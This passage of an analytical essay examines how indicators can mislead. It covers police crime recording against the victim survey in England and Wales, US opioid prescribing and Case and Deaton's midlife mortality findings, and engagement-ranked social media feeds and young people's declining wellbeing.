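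Other evidence also suggests that targets were not the whole explanation. Burglary was a common target, yet officers recorded it much more reliably than violence. The Home Secretary abolished national crime-reduction targets in 2010, but the recording ratio continued to fall for about two more years. However, some middle managers kept setting their own targets, and the long decline began around the time the external audits ended. Targets probably contributed to that decline without causing most of the individual failures. HMIC itself admitted that it had been "a strong promoter of the target culture". Patrick, writing in The Justice Gap's *Whistleblowers' diary*, complained that the inspectorate would in effect "no crime" the matter. After the audit, the police lead on recording acknowledged in NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014) that workload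 and target culture had played a part.

### The crimes the survey did not ask about

The survey was exposing gaps in the police figures, but it had a large gap of its own because its total did not include fraud or computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses. The Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales, Year Ending June 2013* put crimes against adults at 8.5 million, the lowest total in the survey's history and less than half its peak. The following spring's figure was 7.3 million, a fall of 14% in a year. Fraud recorded by the authorities rose by 17% in the same year, according to Your Expert Witness' *Crime survey shows another fall, while reported crime remains steady*.

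The survey's designers built it around burglary, theft, vandalism and violence. Asking the same questions every year made its trend more reliable than that of the police figures, but a new kind of crime could grow without affecting the total. The audit could not fill this gap because it also excluded fraud. Police records gave little indication of the scale because victims seldom report fraud. Even in the year to March 2024, victims had reported only 12% of the fraud incidents found by the survey to the police or Action Fraud, the national reporting centre.

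In January 2015 the Office for National Statistics (2015) was still working on questions to cover the missing crimes. That October it published trial results suggesting about 5.1 million frauds and 2.5 million computer misuse offences a year. The first full year of results, to September 2016, gave lower estimates of 3.6 million and 2.0 million. Adding these to the 6.2 million crimes in the older categories almost doubled the total, to 11.8 million.

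The older decline was still real. The count of 8.5 million was less than half the survey's peak, so the peak must have been above 17 million, and 11.8 million is well below that even though it includes fraud. Fraud also existed in the peak years, but the survey didn't ask about it then. The survey had exaggerated the fall in crime by leaving out a growing part, but nobody can say by how much, because there are no earlier estimates of fraud. The figures also don't show that burglars became fraudsters, since fraud could have grown and burglary fallen without any offender switching from one to the other.

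### When the police count overtook the survey

After 2014 police recording improved, and recorded crime rose while the victim survey continued to show a decline. Anyone who relied on police figures alone would have concluded that violence was rising sharply. In July 2024 the Office for National Statistics attributed most of the difference to better recording. Recording had improved most for violent offences, and the two trends were similar when those were excluded.

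The recording ratio passed 1 in the year to March 2017 and reached 1.63 in the year to March 2024, when the police recorded 63% more crime than victims in the survey said the police knew about. For violence the ratio was 2.64. Good recording alone could not produce a ratio so far above 1, so the police figures now showed that the survey was missing some crime.

The main survey covers people aged 16 and over. A separate survey has covered children aged 10 to 15, but the main estimate does not include its results. Adding them would reduce the violence ratio from 2.64 to about 2.01. The main survey also excludes people in institutions.

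Domestic violence is harder to measure because a victim may not want to tell an interviewer about it, and the abuser may be in the next room. Respondents can therefore also answer the survey's questions on domestic abuse privately. In the year to March 2023, this method found about 491,000 victims of domestic abuse involving force, compared with 72,000 in the interviews. Statisticians cannot simply add this figure to the total number of crimes, because it counts victims rather than incidents.

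The survey also limits how many incidents it counts from one victim, because a few people report so many assaults that including or missing them could swing the national estimate. The limit was originally five incidents in a series. Statisticians later replaced it with the 98th percentile for each type of crime, so incidents above that number are not counted for the 2% of victims who report the most. This makes the trend more stable but leaves out some of the violence against the people who suffer most. In the year to March 2024, the limit reduced the estimate of violent offences from 2.0 million to 1.1 million, although the higher figure is very uncertain, with a range of 1.1 to 3.0 million. Removing the limit would lower the violence ratio from 2.64 to 1.44.

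Adjusted for children, repeat incidents and domestic violence together, the violence ratio rose from 0.51 in the year to March 2016 to 1.01 in the year to March 2020. HMIC's successor also found a large improvement when it checked records directly. It estimated in its 2021 report that police had recorded 92% of the reported crimes they should have recorded, up from 81% in 2014. For violence, the share had risen from 67% to 90%. These were still the latest national estimates available to the statisticians in July 2024.

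By then the police figures had gone ten years without the quality label now called accreditation. A review by the Office for Statistics Regulation (2024) found that forces had improved their recording but still faced barriers to reliable data. The pandemic had interrupted interviews for the victim survey and left it without comparable results for two years. Its estimates for the years to March 2023 and March 2024 were not accredited either.

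## Opioids and midlife deaths in the United States

The national school assessment and the victim survey each check one kind of institution. The rise in American deaths from opioids, the morphine-related drugs that doctors prescribe for pain, involved drug makers, hospitals, the body that accredits hospitals and the public insurer that pays them. Each had a measure that could improve while patients became addicted, and none of those measures counted deaths after patients went home.

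### Pain scores, patient surveys and sales

In the 1990s many doctors believed that hospitals were leaving pain untreated and proposed to measure it. In 1999 the Veterans Health Administration began a campaign to make pain the "fifth vital sign", alongside measures such as pulse and temperature. Staff had to ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 at every visit. In January 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring them to assess and record patients' pain. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, later published a patient survey that asked how often staff had controlled the patient's pain. From October 2012 the answers affected what Medicare paid each hospital.

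Purdue Pharma tracked sales of OxyContin, the opioid it launched in 1996. Sales grew from $48 million in the first year to almost $1.1 billion in 2000, according to Art Van Zee, a Virginia physician who later documented the company's marketing.

A patient who went home with an opioid prescription and became addicted could count as a success on four measures: the pain score had come down, the assessment was on file, the survey answer was favourable and the manufacturer had made a sale. The four measures may not all have raised prescribing, and the evidence for each is very different.

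Recording pain scores seems to have changed little by itself. In 2006 Richard Mularski and colleagues compared 300 visits to a veterans' clinic before the campaign with 300 after it. Doctors started a new painkiller at 8.7% of the earlier visits and 11.0% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjusting treatment to the scores had more effect. Hector Vila and colleagues reported in 2005 that after a Florida cancer hospital began doing this, patient satisfaction rose, but so did oversedation from opioids, from 11.0 to 24.5 cases per 100,000 inpatient days. This is metric drift within one hospital, though it involves drugs given on the ward, not take-home prescriptions.

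Of the suspected causes, the satisfaction survey is the least likely. Jay Lee and colleagues found in 2017 that, among 47 Michigan hospitals, those that prescribed more opioids after surgery did not get better pain ratings. Some hospitals may still have prescribed more in the hope of a better rating, and a comparison between hospitals would not detect any pressure that affected them all equally. The timing is stronger evidence. Opioid prescribing per person peaked between about 2010 and 2012, so the payments tied to the survey, which began in October 2012, cannot have caused the rise. Similarly, OxyContin was already selling at a rate of a billion dollars a year when the accreditation standards took effect, so the standards did not start the growth in prescribing, though they may have helped to sustain it.

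The evidence against the sales drive is much stronger because state laws happened to differ. When OxyContin appeared, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on triplicate forms and report them to the state, which made the drug harder to sell there. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) uses court documents from litigation against Purdue to examine how the policy limited Purdue's early marketing. OxyContin use per person over the next two decades was about 50% lower in the five states than elsewhere, according to NBER's *Tighter Prescription Regulations Limited the Rise of Opioid Use* (2020).

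Before 1996 the five states had higher rates of overdose deaths than the others. Soon after the launch this reversed, and their rates were still growing more slowly twenty years later. Penn LDI's *Opioid Prescriptions Can Lead to Misuse and Poor Job Performance* reports that if the other states had started with the same exposure to OxyContin as these five, they would have had an average of 34% fewer overdose deaths a year between 1996 and 2017, and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths. Five states are a small group, and four of them are among the most populous in the country, so they may differ from the rest in other ways. But the Joint Commission's standards applied in all fifty states, so they cannot explain the difference on their own.

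### What Case and Deaton found

The Princeton economists Case and Deaton (2015) brought the wider harm to public attention in *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans*. Using existing data, they calculated death rates for people aged 45 to 54 from government death records and population estimates based on census surveys, then compared them with rates in France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Sweden.

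From 1978 to 1998 the death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54 fell by 2% a year, the same as the average in the other six countries. After 1998 rates in the other countries kept falling at that pace, while the rate for white non-Hispanic Americans rose by half a percent a year. The table shows deaths per 100,000 people in this age group, from Case and Deaton's published figures.

| Group | 1999 | 2013 | Change |
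|---|---|---|---|
| White non-Hispanic | 381.5 | 415.4 | +33.9 |
| – high school or less | 601.4 | 735.8 | +134.4 |
| – some college, no degree | 291.1 | 287.8 | −3.3 |
| – bachelor's degree or more | 235.1 | 178.1 | −57.0 |
| Black non-Hispanic | 796.7 | 581.9 | −214.8 |
| Hispanic | 333.2 | 269.6 | −63.6 |

Three causes account for the rise among white Americans. Deaths from drug and alcohol poisoning rose by 22.2 per 100,000, suicides by 9.5 and deaths from chronic liver disease by 5.3. These add up to slightly more than the total increase because deaths from other causes fell overall. Among those with a high school education or less, the poisoning rate more than quadrupled, from 13.7 to 58.0.

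Case and Deaton estimated that there would have been 96,000 fewer deaths between 1999 and 2013 if the white death rate had stayed at its 1998 level, and 488,500 fewer if it had kept falling by 1.8% a year, as it had since 1979. The second figure, which is comparable to American deaths from AIDS, got most of the attention. It is based on the assumption that the earlier progress would have continued for another fifteen years, which is reasonable given the experience of the other countries.

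The paper also used health surveys, which showed that between the late 1990s and 2011–2013, the share of middle-aged white Americans who reported chronic joint pain rose by 2.6 percentage points, to about 35%. Reports of neck pain, facial pain and sciatica rose too. These increases raise doubts about the campaign against pain, because they came while hospitals were recording pain more carefully and doctors were prescribing far more drugs for it. But as Case and Deaton noted, pain might have been even more common without the drugs, and the data could not show whether the rise in pain or the rise in opioid use came first.

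### Why it took until 2015

Anyone could have done this calculation years earlier from public files. Few people looked, partly because the national figures were good. In *Losing ground at midlife in America*, a commentary on the paper, Meara and Skinner noted that real GDP per head grew by 16% between 1999 and 2013 and life expectancy rose by 2.1 years. Death rates were falling among people over 65 in every racial and ethnic group, and that age group dominates any national total because it accounts for most deaths. The rise in midlife deaths did not appear in the regular reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that compiles the death records. Case and Deaton suggest that this was because the rise is visible only when deaths are broken down by both age and race.

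The CDC reported that the gap in life expectancy between black and white Americans was narrowing. At ages 45 to 54, the black death rate fell from 2.09 times the white rate in 1999 to 1.40 times in 2013. If white mortality had kept falling as before, the 2013 ratio would have been 1.97. Black Americans had made large gains, but this measure of equality improved mostly because white Americans were dying at higher rates than the earlier trend implied.

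Several people had seen parts of the problem. In 2010, Susan Okie wrote about the rising number of opioid deaths, and Julie Phillips and colleagues described the increase in middle-aged suicides. By 2012, Sam Harper and colleagues had noted that white mortality contributed to the narrowing racial gap. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2012 that life expectancy was falling among the least educated white Americans. The CDC warned about overdoses of prescription painkillers in 2011 and 2013. But the people studying overdoses were not studying suicide or liver disease, and until someone added the three together, it wasn't obvious that these deaths had become numerous enough to reverse the trend in deaths from all causes.

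### An ageing age band

The statisticians Gelman and Auerbach (2015) found a flaw within a month. In *Age-aggregation bias in mortality trends* they pointed out that the group aged 45 to 54 had grown older as the large generation born after the Second World War moved through it. Its average age rose only from 49.3 to 49.7, but death rates in middle age increase by roughly 8% with each year of age, so the extra 0.4 of a year adds about 3% to the group's death rate even if nobody's risk at a given age has changed. Case and Deaton reported a total increase of about 9%.

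Gelman and Auerbach corrected for this by calculating a death rate for each single year of age and averaging the ten rates with fixed weights. The corrected rate rose until 2005 and then levelled off, so the ageing of the group explained about half the rise since 1999 and all of it since 2005. Women's corrected rate rose over the whole period, most clearly in the South, while the early rise among men had almost disappeared by 2013.

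This error made the estimate of 96,000 deaths too high. It affects the comparison with other countries much less, as Gelman and Auerbach stressed, because the bias was around 5% while death rates in the other countries had fallen by around 20%. Even a flat US death rate would still have been alarming when rates elsewhere were falling. Data by single year of age also showed that the problem extended well beyond the original age band. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *Mortality Trends Among Working-Age Whites* (2016), white death rates were higher in 2014 than in 1999 at ages 22 to 56.

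### Education groups that change their members

The comparison by education has a different weakness. Over the decades more Americans have finished high school, so those who have not are a smaller and more disadvantaged group than they used to be. In an invented population of 100,000, the 10,000 people with the least education have a death rate of 1,000 per 100,000, the next 10,000 a rate of 600, and the other 80,000 a rate of 300. If the first two groups both leave school early, the death rate for early leavers is 800. If the second group instead graduates, with no effect on its health, the rate for early leavers rises to 1,000 and the rate for graduates rises from 300 to 333. Both education groups appear to be getting sicker, although nobody's risk has changed and the overall rate is still 400.

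Novosad, Rafkin and Asher (2022), in *Mortality Change among Less Educated Americans*, dealt with this by following fixed positions in the ranking, such as the bottom 10% by education, instead of fixed qualifications. Death records give only a person's broad level of schooling, so the exact rate for the bottom 10% is unknown. But if mortality does not rise with education, the data can be used to calculate upper and lower limits for that rate. They found that the bottom 10% accounted for almost all of the increase in middle-age mortality among white Americans from 1992 to 2018. An earlier methods paper, *Partial Identification of Expectations with Interval Data* (2018), found that for women, the uncorrected figures often overstated rises in mortality by a factor of three or more, and sometimes showed a rise where there had been a fall. The correction made little difference for overdoses, suicide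 and alcohol-related deaths.

The 2015 paper is less exposed to this criticism than later work, because its main finding does not use education and the shares of 45- to 54-year-olds in its three education groups were stable over the period. The criticism matters more for the long comparison in Case and Deaton (2023), *Accounting for the Widening Mortality Gap between American Adults*, which divides people by whether they have a four-year degree. From 2010 to 2019, mortality fell for those with a degree and rose for those without. The gap in life expectancy between the two groups grew from 2.6 years in 1992 to 6.3 in 2019.

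In *Has Mortality Risen Disproportionately for the Least Educated?*, Leive and Ruhm also used fixed ranks but divided people into quarters. Among women, mortality trends were mostly better in higher quarters. Among men, the lowest three quarters often had similar trends. For both sexes, the top quarter's advantage over everyone else grew, so the widening gap is not just a result of changes in who belongs to each education group. It remains unclear whether the harm is best described as a disaster for a tenth of white Americans or as slow progress for three-quarters of the whole population, and the choice would affect who gets help.

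### Drug supply or economic decline

Case and Deaton later called deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide "deaths of despair". They attributed these deaths to disadvantages that built up from one generation to the next, including later marriage, chronic pain and poor job prospects for people without degrees. The rival explanation is that a dangerous product became widely available.

For overdoses, the supply explanation has the better evidence. Economic decline doesn't easily explain why, just after 1996, overdose deaths slowed in the five states with triplicate forms relative to other states. Nor does it easily explain why other rich countries, some with even slower growth in typical earnings, saw no such rise, a difficulty that Case and Deaton raised themselves. The full effect of supply could be larger than the estimated 34% reduction in overdose deaths, because the five states still had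 plenty of OxyContin.

Opioid supply explains the other deaths less well. Suicide and liver disease made up 40% of the combined rise in the three causes to 2013, and although addiction can lead to suicide, opioids are not an obvious cause of the rise in alcoholic liver disease. *Mortality and morbidity in the 21st century* (Case and Deaton, 2017) added that the long decline in deaths from heart disease had slowed and then stopped. *Explaining the Widening Divides in US Midlife Mortality* (Foote, Meara and colleagues, 2025) links the growing education gap in mortality to a change in where Americans die early, as differences between counties grew by 30%. The two explanations are compatible, since a new drug will kill more people in places where more people are in pain or out of work.

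Death records alone were enough to detect the rise in deaths, but not to show that the drug caused it. That required comparing states whose exposure to the drug differed for a reason unrelated to their residents' health.

### Death records as a check

Death records were a good check, unlike hospital pain scores, because almost every death gets a certificate and nobody involved in prescribing or selling opioids could reduce the count by recording deaths differently. The cause of death is easier to get wrong. A coroner may be unsure whether an overdose was suicide or an accident, but that kind of mistake only moves a death between categories that Case and Deaton added together. The total is therefore more reliable than the count for each cause, and more reliable than hospital death ratios, which depend on how staff describe their patients.

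Death records are much less useful as an early warning. An addiction may last for years before it kills, and most addictions never do, so a count of deaths leaves out much of the harm. The CDC estimated that for each death from a prescription painkiller in 2008 there were 10 admissions for treatment, 32 visits to emergency departments and 130 people who were dependent on the drugs or abusing them. The surveys in the 2015 paper showed some of this wider harm. For example, the share of middle-aged white Americans who said they were unable to work nearly doubled, to 9.2%.

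The records also reveal a trend only if someone looks for it. Case and Deaton compared white, black and Hispanic Americans, but left out Native Americans, who were faring worse. The midlife death rate among Native Americans rose by 34% from 2000, to 59% above the white rate, according to *The U.S. Health Care System on the Eve of the Covid-19 Epidemic*. Midlife mortality among black Americans also began to increase in 2014, the year after the original data ended, and deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide are now more common among black than white Americans, according to the review *Qualitative evidence for the determinants of deaths of despair*.

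### The fall in overdose deaths

Overdose deaths peaked at nearly 110,000 in 2022, long after illegally made fentanyl had replaced prescription pills as the main cause, and have fallen every year since. Reuters' *US drug overdose deaths dropped for third straight year in 2025* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 69,973 for 2025, about the same as in 2019 and 14% below the provisional 81,313 for 2024. The final count for 2024 was just over 79,000, which makes the fall closer to 12%. Overdose figures arrive slowly and change afterwards because toxicology tests and coroners' investigations can take months.

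Researchers do not agree on why deaths fell. CBS News' *Overdose deaths fall for 3rd straight year* (2026) lists several possibilities, including more addiction treatment, a shortage of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and wider access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Another is that many of the people most at risk have already died. If so, those earlier deaths would account for part of the improvement in the indicator.

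Life expectancy fell sharply between 2019 and 2021, then recovered to a record 79 years in 2024 (McPhillips, 2026, *US life expectancy reached a record high in 2024*). The age-adjusted death rate for 2025 was 689 per 100,000, the lowest in more than a century of records, so life expectancy probably rose again.

These averages still conceal groups that are doing worse. Overdose deaths fell by another 12% in the year to March 2026, but Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, counted 430 counties where they rose. Some of those rises will be due to chance, since many counties have only a few overdose deaths a year. Chance is less likely to explain the rises of 10% or more in Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico in 2025. That year, the death rate from all causes fell in every age group but rose among American Indians and Alaska Natives,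 according to Straight Arrow News' *Living (longer) in America*.

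## Social media and young people's wellbeing

Population surveys clearly detected a fall in young people's wellbeing in several rich countries, beginning around 2012 as smartphones were spreading. Many people blame social media, whose own indicators looked excellent throughout. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 5.24 billion active users in late 2025 and more than two hours a day for a typical user. Differences between state laws helped researchers trace American overdose deaths to the marketing of one drug, but they have found no comparison as good for explaining the fall in wellbeing.

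### What the platforms optimize

A ranked feed shows a few posts from a large pool. For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. The company assigns a weight to each response, and the posts with the highest weighted totals go to the top.

In an invented example, a like is worth 1 point and a reply 10. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A political insult with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.3 = 0.34, so it appears higher, even if most of the replies are angry. Companies also track total time spent and whether people come back the next day. All these measures are proxies for what the service is worth to its users, because they record what people do with a post but not whether people are glad to have seen it.

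Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in early 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the posts that the ranked feed chose for each participant with the latest posts from accounts the participant followed, and asked participants for their opinions of both. The ranked feed contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and participants did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what participants said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown them fewer posts from the other side. The audit is good evidence of drift in one company's feed, but it concerns politics and does not show how feeds affect teenagers' mental health.

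### Where wellbeing fell and where it rose

In a typical year, the Gallup World Poll interviews about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country and asks them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) uses the poll to compare people under 25 in 2006–2011 with the same age group in 2020–2025.

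| Under-25s | Average, 2006–2011 | Change by 2020–2025 | Used social media in past 30 days (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 7.54 | −0.81 | 95.5% |
| UK and Ireland | 7.33 | −0.42 | 99.7% |
| Western Europe | 7.31 | −0.31 | 96.0% |
| Latin America | 6.40 | +0.26 | 90.3% |

The fall in the first group is about fourteen times its standard error, so sampling error cannot explain it. A change in how people use the scale could explain it only if the change affected only the young, because older people's answers in those four countries hardly changed. The fall was larger in the United States and Canada than in Australia and New Zealand, and slightly larger among young women than young men.

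Most of the world did not share this experience. In 85 of 136 countries, under-25s rated their lives more highly in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010. In eight of ten regions, with about 90% of the world's population, the youngest group's ratings had risen either outright or relative to those of adults.

Reported feelings show a similar pattern. In the four worst-affected countries, the share of young people who had felt sad for much of the previous day rose from 15% to 25%. It rose from 14% to 17% in Western Europe and stayed at 19% in Latin America. Worry increased in all three regions, perhaps partly because of the pandemic, while anger became less common. In a separate American government survey, psychological distress scores among people aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

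### Paying people to leave

The most direct way to find out how an app affects its users is to pay some of them to stop using it. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks. They found in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) that self-reported wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Cass Sunstein points out in his chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) that, after a happier month without Facebook, people still wanted a significant payment to stay away for another.

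Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a version about twenty times larger, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). The participants were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks, and the others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew the study was about leaving the app, which made it less likely that one group would report feeling better just because the researchers seemed to expect it. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

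Leaving Facebook improved a combined index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which did not meet the study's threshold for significance after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. Both effects are small; psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27. Women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.111), but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

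The experiment tested leaving Facebook or Instagram, not giving up social media altogether. People who left Facebook saved 37 minutes a day and spent about three-quarters of that time on other apps, while those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The Instagram result is therefore mostly a comparison between Instagram and its substitutes. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and nobody under 18 took part.

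Allcott and colleagues also analysed the same participants with the methods used in most earlier research, such as comparing heavy and light users. The resulting estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a serious problem for both sides of the debate, since a recent review of the subject drew on 226 correlational studies.

### Why students would pay to lose an app they use

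Each participant in these experiments left while most of their friends stayed. If part of the harm comes from being the one who misses out, these experiments cannot measure it. The study in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) was designed to separate leaving alone from leaving together. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked American college students three questions about TikTok or Instagram.

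They first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to leave the app for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer then drew an offer at random. A student chosen for the study would receive that offer if it was higher than their price, and would otherwise keep the app. This rule gives students a reason to state their true price, because overstating it could make them miss an offer they would have accepted, and understating it could make them leave for too little.

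Next, the researchers described a plan to ask all participating students at the same university to leave the app for money, and asked how much the student would need to be paid to leave in that case. Finally, students said what they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants leave, including themselves. The table shows averages for each app's users.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
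| Payment demanded to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment demanded when the others have also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Payment offered for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The drop from the first row to the second is the ordinary network effect, since an app is worth less when fewer friends use it. The change of sign in the third row is the important result. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on everyone having the app. Non-users were even keener to get rid of it, and 83% of those asked about TikTok would have paid something to do so.

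Some notation shows how the same student can give both answers. Let u(1, X) be a student's wellbeing, in dollars, when they use an app that a share X of other people use, and u(0, X) their wellbeing when they don't use it. Set u(0, 0), a world without the app, at zero. Then:

value of using the app = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the app's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X)

For the average TikTok user, the first value is $55 and the second is −$24, so u(0, X) must be −24 − 55 = −$79. This student is $24 worse off than in a world without TikTok but would be $79 worse off if they alone left, so staying is the sensible choice. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$53 for a student who is the only one to leave.

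Economists usually value a free product by adding up what people would demand to give it up. For 100 average TikTok users, that method gives a benefit of $5,500. But the same 100 people are $2,400 worse off than they would be if TikTok didn't exist, not counting the losses of non-users. The usual method fails as a check measure here because its result rises when life without the product gets worse. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make life worse for non-users. For example, iPhones show messages from other kinds of phone in green bubbles, which some teenagers dread sending. Among users who wished the app gone, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

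### How far to trust the sums

Only 57% of the students who used TikTok and 46% of those who used Instagram agreed to take part. Some who refused cited privacy, and others cited the fear of missing out. The researchers asked everyone in the Instagram group, including those who refused, whether they would prefer a world without the app. Of those who agreed to take part, 57% said yes, compared with 39% of those who refused. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, so selection inflated the result but does not fully explain it.

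The prices users gave also differ from their answers to the direct question. Among TikTok users, 60% gave the app's existence a negative price, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the pattern was reversed, with 46% giving a negative price and 57% preferring a world without it. It seems safe to conclude that at least a large minority of users would rather these apps did not exist, but not that TikTok does more damage than Instagram.

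Students may have doubted that a campus-wide deactivation would ever happen. On average they gave the Instagram version a 45% chance, and those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the app's existence, which suggests that the estimates would have been lower without this doubt. They might also have been lower in term time, because the universities were on summer break, when friends live further apart and an app is probably worth more to each of them.

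Alternatively, students may have been expressing disapproval of technology companies or of other people's scrolling. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps and found that students valued the apps' existence highly. All three apps belong to Google or Apple, so hostility to big companies is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is weaker evidence against disapproval of scrolling, because few people object to their friends using a map. A better control would be an app that people look down on but feel no pressure to join.

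### The argument over the cause

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, is the best-known advocate of the view that social media caused the decline. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause...*, ask separately whether the product is reasonably safe for adolescents and whether it caused the historical trend. On safety, they cite surveys of young people, parents and teachers, internal company documents, and several kinds of study. They argue that direct harms, such as cyberbullying and blackmail with sexual images, are severe and widespread. They also blame social media for the historical trend, but one can accept their whole argument about safety and still doubt this second claim.

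The psychologist Jean Twenge has made a similar case from survey data. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) analysed a 2022 survey of more than 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as use increased. In Western Europe, girls who used it for more than seven hours a day scored almost a point lower on the 0–10 scale. Boys showed the same pattern only in Western Europe and English-speaking countries. But the heaviest users were more likely than light users to give their lives a perfect 10, especially among boys, so the averages hide two very different groups.

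Critics reply that unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones. The psychologist Candice Odgers made this argument in a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, and added that researchers had searched for years without finding the large effects he describes. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had analysed three large surveys of adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Przybylski and a colleague have since examined three prominent reports on social media and adolescents, and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

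The 0.4% figure is weaker evidence than it appears because, when nearly everyone uses social media, comparing people with one another can show only the effect of using it more or less. It cannot show a harm that falls on a whole year group, including those who stay off. Two studies make such a harm plausible. A European analysis in the World Happiness Report finds that internet use goes with higher wellbeing when few of a person's peers use social media, and with lower wellbeing when many do. A study by Luca Braghieri and colleagues found that mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived at American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005. This campus-wide effect is about 40% larger than the effect of individuals leaving Facebook on their own in 2020. It is still under a quarter of the later rise in young Americans' distress, although Facebook in 2005 had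 no news feed and far fewer users.

Regional differences are harder for Haidt and Twenge to explain. If social media harms young people because everyone uses it, the harm should appear in Latin America, where 90% of young people use it, but their life satisfaction has risen. Helliwell and colleagues estimated that heavier American use explained 8% of the difference between the American and Western European declines for girls and 5% for boys. They took the link between use and wellbeing from British and Irish data because American pupils had not answered the life satisfaction question. In those data, the gain associated with a strong rather than weak sense of belonging at school was four times as large for girls as the gain associated with light rather than heavy social media use.

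The same hours on social media may do more harm in some places than in others. In Mexico, people who use WhatsApp and Facebook more tend to be more satisfied with their lives, while people who use Instagram, TikTok and X tend to have more negative feelings. Young people's wellbeing has also fallen less in French-speaking Quebec than in the rest of Canada. Culture or close families may well explain these differences, but such explanations can fit almost any pattern unless someone specifies in advance which countries should suffer. In the World Happiness Report, John Helliwell and his fellow editors call heavy use "an important part of the explanation" in some countries. This claim goes further than the evidence in Helliwell's own chapter, which makes harm to heavy users likely but leaves most of the national decline in wellbeing unexplained.

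A trial that removed social media from whole schools, chosen at random, could change minds on both sides. Odgers objects mainly that the evidence is correlational and the effects are small, so a large, lasting improvement would answer most of her case. Haidt has long argued that the problem is collective and that studies of people who quit alone will understate it. He could not make that objection if whole schools quit together and students felt no better after a year or two. Even a clear success would show only that removing social media helps now. To show that its arrival caused the decline after 2012, researchers would also have to explain why young people did well in some countries where it arrived.

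### Australia's ban

In December 2025 Australia raised the minimum age on ten platforms from 13 to 16. The ban affects friends at the same time, so it comes closer to the students' third question than any deactivation experiment has. If the ban works as intended and Haidt is right, young Australians' wellbeing should improve relative to that of similar teenagers elsewhere.

The first result was an administrative count from January 2026, when the country's online safety regulator announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts belonging to under-16s. Platforms face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent such accounts, so they have strong reasons to report a large number. One child may also have held several accounts, and can open a new one by giving a false age.

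The surveys that detected the decline are poorly suited to judging the ban. Gallup's figures for 2020–2025 include 1,968 people under 25 across the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or about 82 per country each year. If their ages are spread evenly from 15 to 24, only about eight Australians a year are 15, the one age in the poll that the ban covers. The 2022 survey of pupils would have given a much larger baseline, but in Australia it included questions about internet use and none about life satisfaction.

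Researchers will therefore depend on surveys designed for the purpose, preferably with answers from before December 2025 and a comparison group in another country. They will also have to wait several years for the results. A 15-year-old who lost an account when the ban began may already have used it for years, and turns 16 within months. Children who were ten at the time are the first who might spend their early teens without social media, and they will not turn 15 until around 2030.

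## Wellbeing measures beside GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period, and governments watch it more closely than almost any other indicator. It misses most of the harms described so far and counts some of them as gains. OxyContin sales added to American GDP, and so did treating the people who became addicted. Simon Kuznets, one of the economists who designed national income accounts, warned that they were a poor basis for judging a nation's welfare.

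A common proposal is to publish life satisfaction beside GDP as a check. That is worth doing only if the surveys sometimes detect a loss that the standard indicators miss. Advocates often cite Egypt and Tunisia, where life ratings fell in the years before the uprisings of 2011.

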